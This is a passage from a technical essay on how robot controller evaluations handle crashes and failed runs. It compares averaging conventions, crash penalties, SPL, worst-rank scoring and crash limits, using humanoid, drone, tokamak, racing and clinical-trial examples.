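The same choice arises for figures other than the mean. *MimicX* (2026), which trains humanoids to copy movements from video, also reports the error that a run stays below for 95% of its duration. It calculates this error for each run and then averages across runs, so long runs do not get more weight than short ones.

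### Total reward and the price of a crash

Total reward is a sum over steps, so it depends directly on episode length. If every step earns a positive reward, the total mostly measures how long the controller lasted. For example, if accurate tracking earns up to 1 point per step, a controller that earns 0.6 per step for a full 500-step episode collects 300 points, while one that earns 0.95 per step and crashes after 200 steps collects 190. Ranking the first controller higher may well be right, but the total doesn't show that the second was far more accurate until it crashed.

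Xing and colleagues report a version of this score that divides the reward collected by the most a complete run could earn. Steps the robot never reaches earn zero, so the score is the fraction of the movement completed multiplied by the average quality of the completed steps. A score of 0.8 could come from a complete run at 80% quality or from a run that was perfect until it stopped four-fifths of the way through.

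A reader also needs the completion rate to interpret such a score. On the 60 full recordings, both controllers complete every one, so the difference between 0.830 for Xing and colleagues' controller and 0.826 for SuperMimic's comes entirely from quality. On a set of clips with slopes, kerbs and stairs, the scores are 0.860 and 0.848, but Xing and colleagues' controller also completes more clips, so some of its lead comes from staying up more often.

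If each step instead lowers the score, for example by its tracking error, an early crash avoids later deductions. When the deduction equals the error in each second, C loses 1.10 over its 10 seconds and D loses 0.30 before it crashes. A crash penalty of more than 0.80 would rank D below C, but D would still score better by crashing than by finishing unless the penalty exceeded 1.35, the further error it would have accumulated by flying on. With a penalty of 1.00, for example, D scores −1.30 by crashing and −1.65 by finishing.

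The threshold follows from the cost that the crash avoids. Suppose n steps remain, each would cost c, and the penalty P replaces the first of them. Then crashing is worse than continuing only if

P > c × n

If the controller crashes at the start, n is the whole horizon. If the cost varies from step to step, the sum of the remaining costs replaces c × n.

Training methods usually discount future rewards, multiplying a reward j steps ahead by γʲ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The avoided cost is then c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹), and the condition becomes

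P > c × (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side stays below c / (1 − γ) for any horizon, so a fixed penalty can be large enough for episodes of any length.

The two thresholds can be far apart. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) trains a racing drone that issues 90 commands per second, using a discount factor of 0.997. Over a 10-second horizon, a crash penalty has to exceed 900 steps' worth of negative reward without discounting, but only about 311 with it. If a designer set the penalty at 400 steps' worth, crashing at the start would score worse than flying on under the discounted training objective, so the controller would learn to avoid it. But in a results table that adds up the rewards without discounting, a controller that crashed immediately would score better than one that kept flying.

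SkyDreamer has no collision penalty. Its controller earns 5 points for every metre it gets closer to the next gate and up to 30 for passing through a gate, with the most for going through the centre. It loses points for rotating very fast. If the drone hits a gate or the ground, the episode ends with a final reward of zero. Verraest and colleagues found that collision penalties hindered learning and gave no benefit beyond what the loss of future reward already provided.

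The size of that loss makes the finding plausible. A drone flying steadily at 10 m/s towards its gates earns about 0.56 points per step from progress alone. With a discount factor of 0.997, it would lose roughly 185 points of future reward by crashing, before counting any gate rewards. But a drone stuck spinning at the fastest rate the formula counts would lose points by staying in the air, because its rotation penalty of 1.34 points per step outweighs the progress reward. The penalty falls steeply at lower rates, so this should be rare.

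The result does not apply to a controller trained on costs, because ending the episode with a reward of zero encourages crashing. Scores that are not simple sums can have a similar flaw, and a later section describes a driving benchmark in which stopping early could raise the score.

### How humanoid papers treat falls

Research on humanoids that copy human movements has no common rule for averaging error when some runs fail. Some papers use the survivor-only average, which includes only the movements that the robot tracks successfully. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do this in *SONIC*, and Kolesnichenko and colleagues do the same for SONIC-K1.

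Results from Kolesnichenko and colleagues show how hard such an average can be to interpret. They trained SONIC-K1 further to cope with the delay between a command and the motor's response. With a delay of 40 milliseconds, the first version passes the official test on 70.4% of clips with an error of 16.1 mm, and the newer one passes 89.4% with an error of 16.9 mm. The first version looks slightly more accurate, but its average leaves out almost three times as many clips. It may still be the more precise of the two, since without a delay its error is 15.3 mm, compared with 17.0 mm for the newer version, at similar success rates.

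*Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of adapting human movements to a robot's proportions. It includes failed runs in its tracking errors, which cover every frame until the robot falls or the movement ends. With one method, PHC, the controllers for two long dances fail in all 100 trials but still have a tracking error. An average over only the successful runs would have no value for those dances. PHC's mean error over the 21 movements is 248 mm and its median is 112 mm, so a few movements account for much of the mean. The two failed dances could well be among them.

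Byun, Jeong and colleagues (2026) study how a robot can pass from one movement to another in *Robot Motion Transition with a Human Motion Prior*. They average the error over each run until it ends, including runs that fail, then give equal weight to all 1,024 runs of a movement pair and to all 18 pairs. On the Unitree G1 robot, the methods with higher success rates also have lower errors. The best succeeds in 80.7% of runs with a velocity error of 0.23 m/s, and the worst in 50.7% with 0.53 m/s. Their clips last only a few seconds, so there is less time for an easy opening than in a two-minute dance.

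*MimicAll* (2026), which tests controllers on many humanoid bodies, averages only the steps before the first tracking failure. This excludes the failing step, which may be the worst of the run.

| Paper | Error covers | Distortion it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues; Kolesnichenko and colleagues | successful clips only | difficult clips drop out along with the failures |
| Araújo and colleagues | all frames until a fall or the end | an early fall is judged on the opening; a long struggle raises the error |
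| Liu and colleagues | the executed part of each run | the same two |
| Cao and colleagues | frames before failure | the same two |
| *MimicAll* | steps before the first failure, without the failing step | an early failure is judged on the opening |
| Xing and colleagues; Byun and colleagues | each run up to its end, with equal weight per run | a brief failed run counts as much as a full one, whether its error is low or high |

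The same runs can produce different rankings depending on the averaging convention. Half of D's flights crash after four seconds, and its error is 0.165 m over successful flights, 0.139 m over all steps flown and 0.12 m with equal weight per flight. A controller that never crashes and averages 0.13 m would beat D under the first two conventions and lose to it under the third.

The rule for ending a run also affects the figures, because a looser rule lets the robot fall for longer before the run ends, and those frames enter the average. In their own tests, Cao and colleagues stop a run when the pelvis height is more than 0.30 m off, while Liu and colleagues allow 0.25 m and also check the wrists and ankles. *MimicX* requires a violation to last for five frames, then dates the failure to the first of them.

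Error columns from different papers may not measure the same quantity. Liu and colleagues report joint angles in radians, Byun and colleagues report velocities, and most of the others report positions in millimetres. Position error also depends on the reference point. In Xing and colleagues' full-length runs, the error is 1,045 mm measured in the room and about 40 mm measured relative to the pelvis.

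Even without crashes, the columns may not be comparable. SONIC's error is 23.7 mm in the paper that introduced it and 29.7 mm on the walking clips of Cao and colleagues, where it completes every run. Failed runs cannot explain that gap, so it must come from the clips, the test set-up or the released version of the network.

Results do agree when two groups use the same protocol. Cao and colleagues also ran SONIC and Humanoid-GPT on HumanTracker's test clips, using the benchmark's simulation set-up, robot model and failure rule. In all four families of movement, their joint errors are within 0.002 radians of those Liu and colleagues published, and their success rates are within two percentage points.

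## Can accuracy be measured so that the time of the crash does not matter?

Drone D looked more accurate than drone C only because D's average stopped after four easy seconds. Over those same four seconds, C has the lower average error. The same correction works for the two humanoids that fall after a push. Over the first five seconds, the weaker controller's average error is 0.12 m and the better one's is 0.10 m. The better controller kept its robot up for longer, and those extra seconds no longer raise its average.

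A common-horizon average measures every controller's performance over the same initial steps from each start. For each start, the tester picks a cutoff step, often the one at which some controller failed, and ignores everything after it for all controllers. This needs no new runs, only a log of the error at every step.

### A test in which feedback looked nearly worthless

In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) scored the same runs with and without such a cut. They simulated a tokamak modelled on MAST-U, a British fusion machine. Every half millisecond, a controller adjusts the voltages of 12 magnetic coils to hold a ring of plasma in the right place and shape. An episode ends early if the plasma drifts too far, touches the wall or loses its current, if a coil exceeds its limit, or if the simulator can no longer solve its equations. Five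 scenarios with three random starts each give 15 episodes of up to 100 steps, so a controller that never fails survives 1,500 steps in total.

The study compared three ways of running the coils. In the first, which has no feedback, the coils follow a fixed schedule of voltages. The second uses the reference controller, a reconstruction of the design that ran MAST-U in 2022 and 2023. The third uses a new controller from Praxist, a system of AI agents that writes and tests designs over many rounds. Neither feedback controller is a neural network, but the averages would behave the same way for neural networks. Both controllers read the true state of the plasma from the simulator instead of estimating it from noisy sensors, so the results do not show that either would work on a real machine.

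The error combines the distances from up to nine targets into one unitless number. The table gives its 95th percentile, the level that 95% of the scored steps stay below.

| | No feedback | Reference controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps survived, of 1,500 | 1,039 | 1,222 | 1,264 |
| Episodes completed, of 15 | 4 | 11 | 10 |
| Error, full horizon | 4.89 | 4.42 | 4.65 |
| Error, common horizon | 4.89 | 2.99 | 2.86 |

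The full-horizon row is an up-to-crash figure because it includes every step a controller survives. By this measure, feedback lowers the error by only 5% to 10%, even though the plasma is unstable and 11 of the 15 episodes fail without feedback.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the same effect that penalised the better of the two humanoids, where the controller that survives longer adds more high-error steps. In an uncontrolled plasma, the vertical displacement doubles about every three steps, so an episode without feedback ends soon after it goes wrong and adds few high-error steps.

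For each start, the common horizon ends when the episode without feedback ended. Over that horizon, feedback lowers the error by about 40%, which is much closer to what one would expect on an unstable machine.

The ranking of the two feedback controllers also reverses. The new one has lower error on the common horizon but higher error on the full horizon, so it loses its early lead in the later steps. Both differences are small, about 4% and 5%.

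Survival doesn't show which controller is better either, because the new controller survives more steps but completes fewer episodes. The reference controller's 11 complete episodes account for 1,100 of its steps, which leaves 122 for the four it failed to complete, or about 30 each. The new controller failed to complete five episodes, but those lasted about 53 steps on average. The choice between them depends on whether a late failure is less bad than an early one.

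The differences are also small compared with the variation between repeated tests. When Li and colleagues ran the new controller again under the same protocol, it survived 1,298 steps and completed 11 episodes. The number of steps changed by 34, compared with the controller's 42-step lead over the reference controller. With a different routine for resetting the simulator, the same controller survived 894 steps, fewer than when the coils ran without feedback in the published comparison. The common-horizon figures support the conclusion that feedback helps a good deal, but they don't show which feedback controller is better.

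### What the cut leaves out

The cut removes at least 225 of the new controller's 1,264 steps and at least 183 of the reference controller's 1,222. These are all late steps, where the two controllers differ most.

In one scenario without disturbances, the two controllers' common-horizon errors are almost equal, at 2.76 for the reference controller and 2.81 for the new one, but their full-horizon errors are 13.46 and 3.76. Li and colleagues credit the new controller's direct feedback on the plasma's shape and axis position with keeping its late errors bounded. In the main shape-control scenario, the common-horizon errors are also close, at 2.63 for the reference controller and 2.55 for the new one, but the new controller has the larger full-horizon error, at 8.50 compared with 4.18. Someone who needs to hold a plasma for the whole 50 milliseconds would want to know about both differences,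 and Li and colleagues report both horizons.

The starts where control matters most also get the least weight. The four episodes that survive without feedback are 27% of the starts but supply 400 of the 1,039 steps before the cut, or 38%. The other 11 supply about 58 steps each. Averaging within each start before averaging across starts would weight the starts equally, but those where the plasma failed soonest would still have very short records.

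The stretch is also not necessarily common to all three. The cut limits each episode to the length that the plasma survived without feedback, but a feedback controller can fail before then. This may well have happened, since the reference controller's failures came after about 30 steps on average. A stricter cut would stop every controller at the earliest failure among them, but it would discard even more of each episode.

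A subtler problem with measuring the benefit of feedback this way is that a stretch ending at the baseline's failure includes all of that failure but leaves out any later failure by the other controllers. The 40% gap fairly describes those particular steps, but it partly reflects where the stretch ends. Ending it ten steps earlier might have shown a smaller gap.

The same thing probably happens in *MimicX*, where a humanoid has to cross a simulated forest. One controller fails in all three runs and another completes all three. Over the steps before the failure, the 95th-percentile body error is 83 cm for the controller that fails and 17 cm for the one that finishes. A robot that is 83 cm from where it should be may already be starting to fail.

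### When the weakest controller sets the horizon

If every record is cut at the earliest failure among the controllers compared, adding one that crashes early can change how the others rank. Suppose a controller E flies the same path as C and D with a steady error of 0.06 m. Over the full ten seconds, C averages 0.11 m, so E ranks above C. If D is added to the test, its crash cuts every record to four seconds. C then averages 0.05 m and ranks above E, although both flew exactly as before.

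Li and colleagues measure accuracy only until a fixed baseline controller fails, so adding a new controller to the comparison doesn't change the evaluation period. The period is still short if the baseline fails early.

The effect can be large. *MimicX* repeatedly trains a controller a little further and compares each new version's accuracy with the current one's over the steps that both complete. On a broad jump, the starting controller failed after about 40 of 336 steps, so the comparison with it could cover only about an eighth of the movement, even for the first version that completed the jump. Later versions had to match a controller that could complete the whole jump.

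Besides this check, *MimicX* requires a new version to last at least as long as the current one in every repeat. On a kung fu routine, two new versions earned more training reward than the current controller but lasted only 677 and 689 steps in their worst runs, against 879, so the procedure rejected both. An error averaged over the shared steps would not have shown that their runs were shorter.

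*MimicX* reports error over a whole movement only if the controller completes every required run. This prevents crashes from determining which runs or steps count, but it would leave all three tokamak controllers without an overall error figure, because each lost at least four episodes.

Another option is to fix the horizon before the test. *MimicAll* uses windows of 10, 20 and 30 seconds that begin at the same points for every method, so nobody can choose a convenient length after seeing the results. But a robot that fails after seven seconds has no ordinary tracking error for the last three seconds of even the shortest window. *MimicAll* averages position error only up to the first failure, so a fixed window gives a common horizon only if every controller survives it.

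### Letting the simulation run on

In simulation, the tester can often let the run continue after a failure and average performance to the horizon, which gives a run-through average. Jayanti and colleagues use one for their humanoids. Their software records when a robot exceeds a failure limit but does not reset the robot, so the attempt continues to the last frame of the movement and every attempt counts for its full length.

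They compared SONIC, the general motion tracker, used as released, with controllers they had trained for each task. All of the controllers received the intended movement, but only the task-trained ones also received information about the surroundings.

| Task | Controller | Joint error | Position error | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a box | SONIC | 0.114 rad | 0.462 m | 8.0% |
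| | Task-trained | 0.182 rad | 0.076 m | 99.5% |
| Place a box on a table | SONIC | 0.100 rad | 0.526 m | 0.0% |
| | Task-trained | 0.296 rad | 0.128 m | 71.1% |
| Climb stairs | SONIC | 0.326 rad | 1.399 m | 0.2% |
| | Task-trained | 0.087 rad | 0.056 m | 99.7% |

On both box tasks, SONIC has the lower joint error but almost always fails. Every attempt runs to the end, so missing data cannot explain this. Joint error measures posture, but success depends on where the box ends up. A robot can bend down, close its arms and straighten up in nearly the right posture while standing half a metre from where it should be. The task-trained controller presumably has to depart from the recorded posture to keep hold of a real load.

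So a run-through average can remove the advantage of an early crash and still favour a controller that fails at the task. The choice of error measure also matters. Position error ranks the controllers correctly on both box tasks, which a tester who reported only joint angles would have missed.

### What an error means after a fall

In the stairs row, SONIC's position error is 1.4 m, but it isn't clear how much of that comes from inaccurate tracking and how much from the robot being left behind by the movement it was meant to copy.

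Drone D shows how arbitrary the second part can be. If D lies where it fell while its intended position moves on at 1 m/s, its errors in the remaining six seconds are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 m (ignoring its height when it crashed), and its run-through average is 2.13 m. If the intended position moved at 2 m/s, the average would be 4.23 m, even if D had flown just as well before the crash. The average would be lower if the path looped back over the wreck.

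The time of the crash still affects this average, but now an earlier crash scores worse, which is reasonable. On the slower path, D would average 0.41 m if it crashed after the eighth second instead of the fourth. However, the size of the penalty for crashing earlier depends on the speed and shape of the path, not on a deliberate choice.

Errors after a fall are more informative if the robot can get up. In *StableMimic*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid controller to recover from a fall and then resume the movement. They pushed the robot over in 100 simulated trials, and it recovered in all of them. An up-to-crash average would not distinguish this controller from one that stayed on the floor, whereas recovery can improve a run-through average.

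Even then, measuring accuracy requires deciding where the robot should be. After a recovery, the controller shifts the intended path to the robot's new position, because the original path may be out of reach. The robot could copy the movement well and still remain metres from the original path.

The *StableMimic* tests also measure behaviour after a fall separately, over exactly three seconds from the moment the robot counts as fallen. Because this window is the same length for every fall, the testers can compare limb movement and motor load across trials, including those in which the robot never gets up.

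Tests on real hardware can rarely continue after a crash. A drone with broken propellers cannot fly the rest of its path, and a fallen humanoid that keeps trying to follow its reference motion may thrash its limbs and damage itself or something nearby. A simulation may also be unable to continue. In the tokamak test, one type of failure occurs when the simulator can no longer solve its equations, which leaves no plasma state to compare with the targets. A common-horizon average is still possible in both cases because it needs only the log from before the failure. On hardware, however, the tester can match the starting conditions only approximately, because gusts differ from run to run.

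### Separate runs for success and accuracy

*Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs each test movement in two ways. In the success runs, the simulation stops if the robot's body or limbs stray too far from the reference. In the tracking runs, the simulation continues to the end of the movement and every frame counts towards the error. The test covers 8,802 movements, each with ten noisy repeats.

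This protocol prevents a strict failure rule from shortening the accuracy measurement. Failures still affect the error, however, because a robot that would have failed a success run can spend much of its tracking run on the floor.

Their results show why that matters. They compared the robot's performance with and without a module that corrects the commands to the body and hands. With the module, success rose from 89.03% to 89.29%, but the average body-position error also rose, from 4.26% to 4.51% of the robot's height. The module may make tracking slightly worse in general. But about 11% of runs fail, so the whole increase could also come from those runs, if their average error rose by about 2.3% of the robot's height. The two averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

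If runs continue after failure and the software logs the step at which each run first breaks the failure rule, the tester can calculate the success rate, the error before failure and the error after it from a single set of runs.

The team also ran a smaller test on 50 movements that involve handling objects, and every version of the controller completed every run. They could therefore compare errors over the whole movement without cutting runs short or needing a rule for fallen robots. The module reduced the error in the distance between the wrists from 10.3 cm to 4.6 cm, and neither crashes nor their timing can explain that difference. The drawback is that the test contains only movements the robot can already complete.

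## Can crashes be counted inside the performance score?

The averages in the last two sections measure accuracy and leave crashes to a separate figure. A tester can instead combine the two by giving each crashed episode a value, such as a long lap time or a score of zero, and averaging it with the rest. The result is an all-episode score. Every episode started has a value, so none can drop out of the average. If a fraction q of the episodes crash, the others average m, and each crash receives the value V, then

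all-episode score = (1 − q) × m + q × V

The difficulty is choosing V. Suppose Racer A laps a track in 10 s and never crashes, while Racer B laps in 9 s but crashes on 20% of its laps. The table shows three ways to penalize Racer B for its crashes, and the penalty at which the two racers tie.

| What happens after a crash | Racer B's average | Tie with Racer A |
|---|---|---|
| The car continues, and the tester adds P seconds to the lap | 9 + 0.2 × P | P = 5 s |
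| The tester replaces the lap with a fixed time V | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × V | V = 14 s |
| The car repeats the lap until it finishes, and each failure costs F seconds | 9 + 0.25 × F | F = 4 s |

The first two ties are equivalent, since 9 + 5 = 14. The third is lower because Racer B starts an average of 1.25 laps for each one it finishes, so its score includes 0.25 crash penalties per completed lap instead of 0.2 per lap started.

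Each rule therefore sets an exchange rate between speed and crashes. From the same results, a tester who adds 3 s per crash ranks Racer B first, with an average of 9.6 s, while one who adds 10 s ranks it second, with an average of 11 s.

The replacement time for a crashed lap also has to be longer than any time the car might finish in. If a crashed lap counts as 14 s, a damaged car that would otherwise finish in 16 s gets a better score by crashing.

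### Five seconds per crash

*Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* also uses a five-second penalty in its car-racing experiments, following the Roboracer competitions for one-tenth-scale cars. Each simulated race lasts five laps, and the paper reports collisions per lap beside the total race time, so readers can subtract the penalties and see how they affected the ranking.

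The table compares some learned controllers that crash with classical ones that had no recorded collisions. "Plain RL" is a network trained by reinforcement learning alone, and "residual" is a network that corrects a classical controller's commands. Stanley follows a racing line computed in advance, and follow-the-gap steers towards the largest gap in its laser scan.

| Track | Controller that crashes | Crashes per race | Race time | Time without penalties | Crash-free rival | Penalty at which they tie |
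|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Plain RL | 1.0 | 55.7 s | 50.7 s | Stanley, 55.7 s | 5.0 s |
| Paris | Plain RL | 0.95 | 41.1 s | 36.3 s | Stanley, 39.7 s | 3.6 s |
| Istanbul | Residual | 6.2 | 86.4 s | 55.4 s | Follow-the-gap, 69.6 s | 2.3 s |
| Munich | Plain RL | 2.05 | 41.9 s | 31.6 s | Stanley, 32.8 s | 0.6 s |

London almost exactly matches the invented example, with a crash on every fifth lap and a tie at a penalty of 5 s. The two race times differ by a hundredth of a second, so a slightly different penalty would decide the winner. On Munich, Stanley wins if the penalty per crash is more than about 0.6 s, which most people would probably accept. These ties are approximate because the car restarts from the centreline after a crash, which may lose it time or may save it from missing a corner.

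The paper's proposed controller would still rank first if the other controllers' crashes weren't penalized. It has the lowest time on all 12 tracks in the main results, and its collision rate rounds to zero.

A five-second penalty for a crash makes sense for a team entering a Roboracer race, since the organisers will apply it, but others have no particular reason to use it. Even the training used a different penalty: a collision subtracted as much reward as a network earned for 50 m of progress, or about 10 s of driving at 5 m/s.

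### No credit for failure

In robot navigation, the standard score gives a failed episode zero. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed it for a working group that wanted a single main measure for robots that have to find their way to a goal. They called it success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the robot took. A successful episode scores 1 if the robot takes the shortest route and 0.5 if it travels twice as far. By default, an episode succeeds only if the robot signals that it has finished while within two body widths of the goal.

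SPL equals the success rate multiplied by the average route efficiency of the successful episodes, which fixes the trade-off between success and efficiency. In examples from Anderson and colleagues, a robot that takes the shortest route but fails half its episodes scores 0.5, as does a robot that always succeeds but takes routes twice as long as necessary. A hospital that needs its medicines delivered would hardly consider the two robots equal.

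The same formula can score the two racers if lap time replaces route length. If T is the fastest possible lap time, Racer A scores T/10 and Racer B scores 0.8 × T/9, so Racer A scores higher for any T. Racer B would have to lap in 8 s to match Racer A's score.

*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) proposes a variant of SPL that uses time. It points out that the shortest path is often not the fastest, since a robot may have to slow down for tight turns, and that SPL doesn't penalise a robot for pausing or turning on the spot. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that all-or-nothing success makes the average noisy, and that the same detour lowers the score more on a short route than on a long one. A one-metre detour lowers the score to 0.67 on a two-metre route, but only to 0.95 on a twenty-metre one. The paper therefore warns against comparing SPL between test sets with very different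 route lengths.

Researchers still use the score despite these objections. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it "a key metric".

A more serious weakness of SPL is that it doesn't distinguish crashes from other failures. A robot that stops just outside the goal area, one that never moves and one that falls down the stairs all score zero. A robot that hits the furniture on its way also loses no points if it still arrives by a short route. Anderson and colleagues suggest reporting contacts with obstacles separately.

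### Ranking every crash last

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a patient dies before a measurement is due. One answer is worst-rank scoring, which ranks every patient who died below every survivor and then compares the treatment groups by rank. This avoids having to give death a value on the measurement's own scale, such as minutes of exercise. Lachin (1999) analysed the method's statistical properties in *Worst-Rank Score Analysis with Informatively Missing Observations in Clinical Trials*. Trials were already using the method by then, and Lachin cites a 1989 paper by Wittes, Lakatos and Probstfield for the practice.

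Lachin's example is a trial of the drug vesnarinone in 80 patients with heart failure, half of them on a placebo. The outcome was the change over 12 weeks in how long patients could exercise. By the end, five placebo patients and one vesnarinone patient had died, and two more placebo patients had become too ill to continue. The analysis compares pairs of patients, one from each group, and calculates the chance that the vesnarinone patient did better minus the chance that the placebo patient did better. Among the patients tested at 12 weeks, the difference was 0.13, well within chance variation. When the eight patients who had died or become too ill were included and ranked last, it was 0.26, just large enough for conventional statistical significance.

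An editorial objected that such an analysis inevitably leads to the conclusion that "patients who live longer feel better". Lachin replies that the test is unbiased for the narrower question of whether a treatment improves survival, exercise or both without making either worse. The test has little power if the treatment helps one and harms the other, but Lachin considers such a treatment "of little interest".

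An important case for learned controllers is a gain in speed that comes with more crashes, and worst-rank scoring handles it badly. If we draw one lap from each racer at random, Racer B has the better lap 80% of the time and Racer A 20%, so the difference is 0.6 in Racer B's favour, even though every crash ranks below every finish. The result would be the same if Racer B lapped in 9.99 s, and Racer B would stay ahead until it crashed on half its laps. Ranks ignore the size of each advantage, so every lap on which Racer B is slightly faster counts as a full win.

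The method suits tracking tests better, because large errors and crashes often occur together in them. One controller will therefore often have both smaller errors and fewer crashes, and Lachin's proof covers that case.

A tester can also break ties between crashes by ranking earlier ones lower. *Functional Loss and Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* recommends ranking deaths this way instead of giving them all the same score, because fewer ties mean more statistical power. It also warns that the combined result reflects survival as well as physical function. A ranking of flights would likewise reflect crashes as well as tracking accuracy, so a tester could not report it as a measure of tracking accuracy alone.

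Some clinical trials assign a score to death. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* warns that changing this score changes the quantity being estimated. Likewise, race times with a 5-second crash penalty measure a different quantity from race times with a 10-second penalty. Even a simple scoring rule can be hard to apply consistently. The analysis plan for *PRECIOUS*, a stroke trial, scores death one unit worse than any living value, but it gives death a 0 on one quality-of-life scale that runs from −0.5 to 1.

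### Repeating failed attempts

If a machine can try again after a failure, the tester can measure the cost of a crash instead of choosing it. The score is then the average time needed to get one success, including the failures before it:

E[T] = E[T success] + ((1 − p) / p) × E[T failure]

Here p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, E[T success] is the average length of a successful attempt, and E[T failure] is the average time lost to a failed one. If attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. All but the last of these fail, so the average number of failures is 1/p − 1, or (1 − p)/p.

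The formula comes from research on search algorithms, which look for the best solution to a numerical problem and can restart if they get stuck. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Price. Auger and Hansen (2005) give the general derivation in *Performance Evaluation of an Advanced Local Search Evolutionary Algorithm*. They wanted to compare fast, unreliable algorithms with slower, more reliable ones.

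The average time per success can be calculated from test data by dividing the total time spent on all attempts by the number of successes. In 100 attempts, Racer B spends 720 s on its 80 finished laps. If each of its 20 crashes adds 4 s, the total is 800 s, or 10 s per finished lap. If it typically crashes halfway round, after 4.5 s, it averages 10.1 s and does worse than Racer A even if putting the car back takes no time. With a 20-second reset after each crash, its average is 15.1 s.

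The independence assumption is weak for machines because some starts are harder than others. Suppose half of Racer B's laps are on a wet track, and it crashes on 40% of those laps and never on a dry one. Its crash rate is still 20%. But if it has to repeat a failed wet lap in the wet, it fails 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 times for each wet lap it finishes, or an average of 0.33 times per finished lap. The tie with Racer A then falls from 4 s to 3 s. If the track is sometimes too wet for Racer B ever to finish, the expected time is infinite.

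Hansen and colleagues also note that the score is undefined if no attempt succeeds, can depend heavily on when a failed attempt stops, and is unreliable when successes are rare. For example, four successes in 15 attempts are not significantly better than none in 15, but only the first result has a score.

The formula also assumes that a second attempt is possible. A warehouse robot that drops a box can usually pick it up again, so its expected time is how long the task will take on average in practice. If a drone breaks its propellers, the calculation has to include the repair, and for a car carrying passengers it makes no sense.

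### Including crashed episodes without pricing them

A tester can include crashed episodes in an average without choosing a score for a crash. In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) train controllers to do a task while staying within safety limits. Their average tracking errors for two simulated drones include episodes that end in a crash. They describe no penalty or replacement value for these episodes, which are averaged in with their own tracking errors.

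In the first test, a drone follows a circle inside a narrow band of altitudes. Its error at each step is the sum of the squared errors in six quantities that describe its position, speed, tilt and rotation. This error is averaged over the steps of each episode, then over episodes. Because each episode's average includes only the steps up to any crash, and every episode counts equally, an early crash can still lower the average error.

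In the second, a drone has to reach a target state and stay there. The error is the sum of the differences in position, velocity and angle between the drone's final state and the target. If the drone crashes, its final state is presumably its state when the episode ended. The target is at ground level, so a drone that hits the ground near it could have a small position error.

Li, Kim and Herbert list the crash and violation rates beside the error when they compare versions of their controller. Over 500 episodes, the default version has an average final error of 0.321, crashes once and breaks a safety limit in 11 episodes. Another version, which checks more candidate actions during training, has an error of 0.454 with no crashes or violations. A reader who saw only the error would choose the default. Adding a penalty of more than about 6 to the error of each episode with a violation would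 reverse the order. But most people have no idea whether 6 units of combined position, velocity and angle is a reasonable penalty.

### What a single number is good for

Training produces many versions of a network, and software has to choose one to keep. If one version is faster and another crashes less, an all-episode score gives the software a rule for choosing between them. Competitions also need such a rule to pick a winner.

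A single score also makes missing runs harder to overlook. If someone loses the records of Racer B's 20 crashed laps, its survivor-only average is still 9 s and looks normal. An all-episode score over 100 laps would have 20 missing values, and the tester would have to explain them or fill them in.

But a reader can't tell how much of the combined score comes from crashes. With a 5-second penalty, an average of 10 s could describe either racer, and a buyer who has to pay for repairs would want to know which. Equal penalties also don't reflect how bad each crash was. Under the Roboracer rule, a car that scrapes a wall and one that hits it head-on both lose 5 s. A designer could set larger penalties for worse crashes, or multiply the score by a factor for each crash, as the driving benchmark in the next section does, but every extra category of crash needs its own penalty.

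### Setting a crash limit first

A tester can set a maximum crash rate, reject every controller above it and rank the rest by performance, instead of including a crash penalty in the score. With a limit of 10%, Racer B is rejected and Racer A wins, but with a limit of 25%, both qualify and Racer B wins because it is faster.

Li, Kim and Herbert use a rule of this kind in two tests where simulated robots have to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit. A method qualifies if it averages at most 25 steps over the speed limit per 1,000-step episode. (Speeding is not a crash, but the ranking works the same way.) In the HalfCheetah test, a method called RAC earns by far the highest reward, 5,014, but doesn't qualify because it averages 392 steps over the limit. Safe Score Matching ranks first among the methods that qualify, with a reward of 2,754 and an average that rounds to zero steps over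 the limit. The main attraction of a limit on violations is that a method that exceeds it is excluded however fast its robot moves.

Below the limit, however, violations cost nothing, as the results of the Swimmer test show.

| Method | Reward | Steps over the speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | 75 | 14.5 |
| ALGD | 49 | 6.5 |
| Safe Score Matching | 45 | 0.5 |
| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 |
| CAL | 31 | 27.9 (out) |

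RAC ranks first, although it speeds about 29 times as often as Safe Score Matching. Its cost of 14.5 is an average over five separately trained networks, with a standard deviation of 28.4. Costs can't be negative, so this spread means at least one of the five averaged well over 25. RAC qualifies on average, but someone who trained it once could easily end up with a network that doesn't.

A limit also turns small differences in crash rate into large differences in rank, and short tests measure crash rates poorly. In a 20-lap test with a limit of 10%, Racer B would qualify by luck about one time in five, by crashing no more than twice. Testers therefore need enough episodes to tell whether a controller's crash rate is above or below the limit.

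A strict limit on crash rate also reduces the survivorship bias in whatever average the tester uses afterwards. Suppose a controller crashes on 1% of its flights, and those flights would have had ten times the tracking error of the others. Leaving them out would make its average error about 8% too low. That bias is small compared with the bias at a crash rate of 36%, but it could still reverse the ranking of two controllers whose errors differ by 5%.

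## What happened when a driving benchmark multiplied progress by penalties?

The CARLA leaderboard ranks driving systems by one combined score. In 2024, at least two of the leading teams raised that score by stopping the car long before the end of the route.

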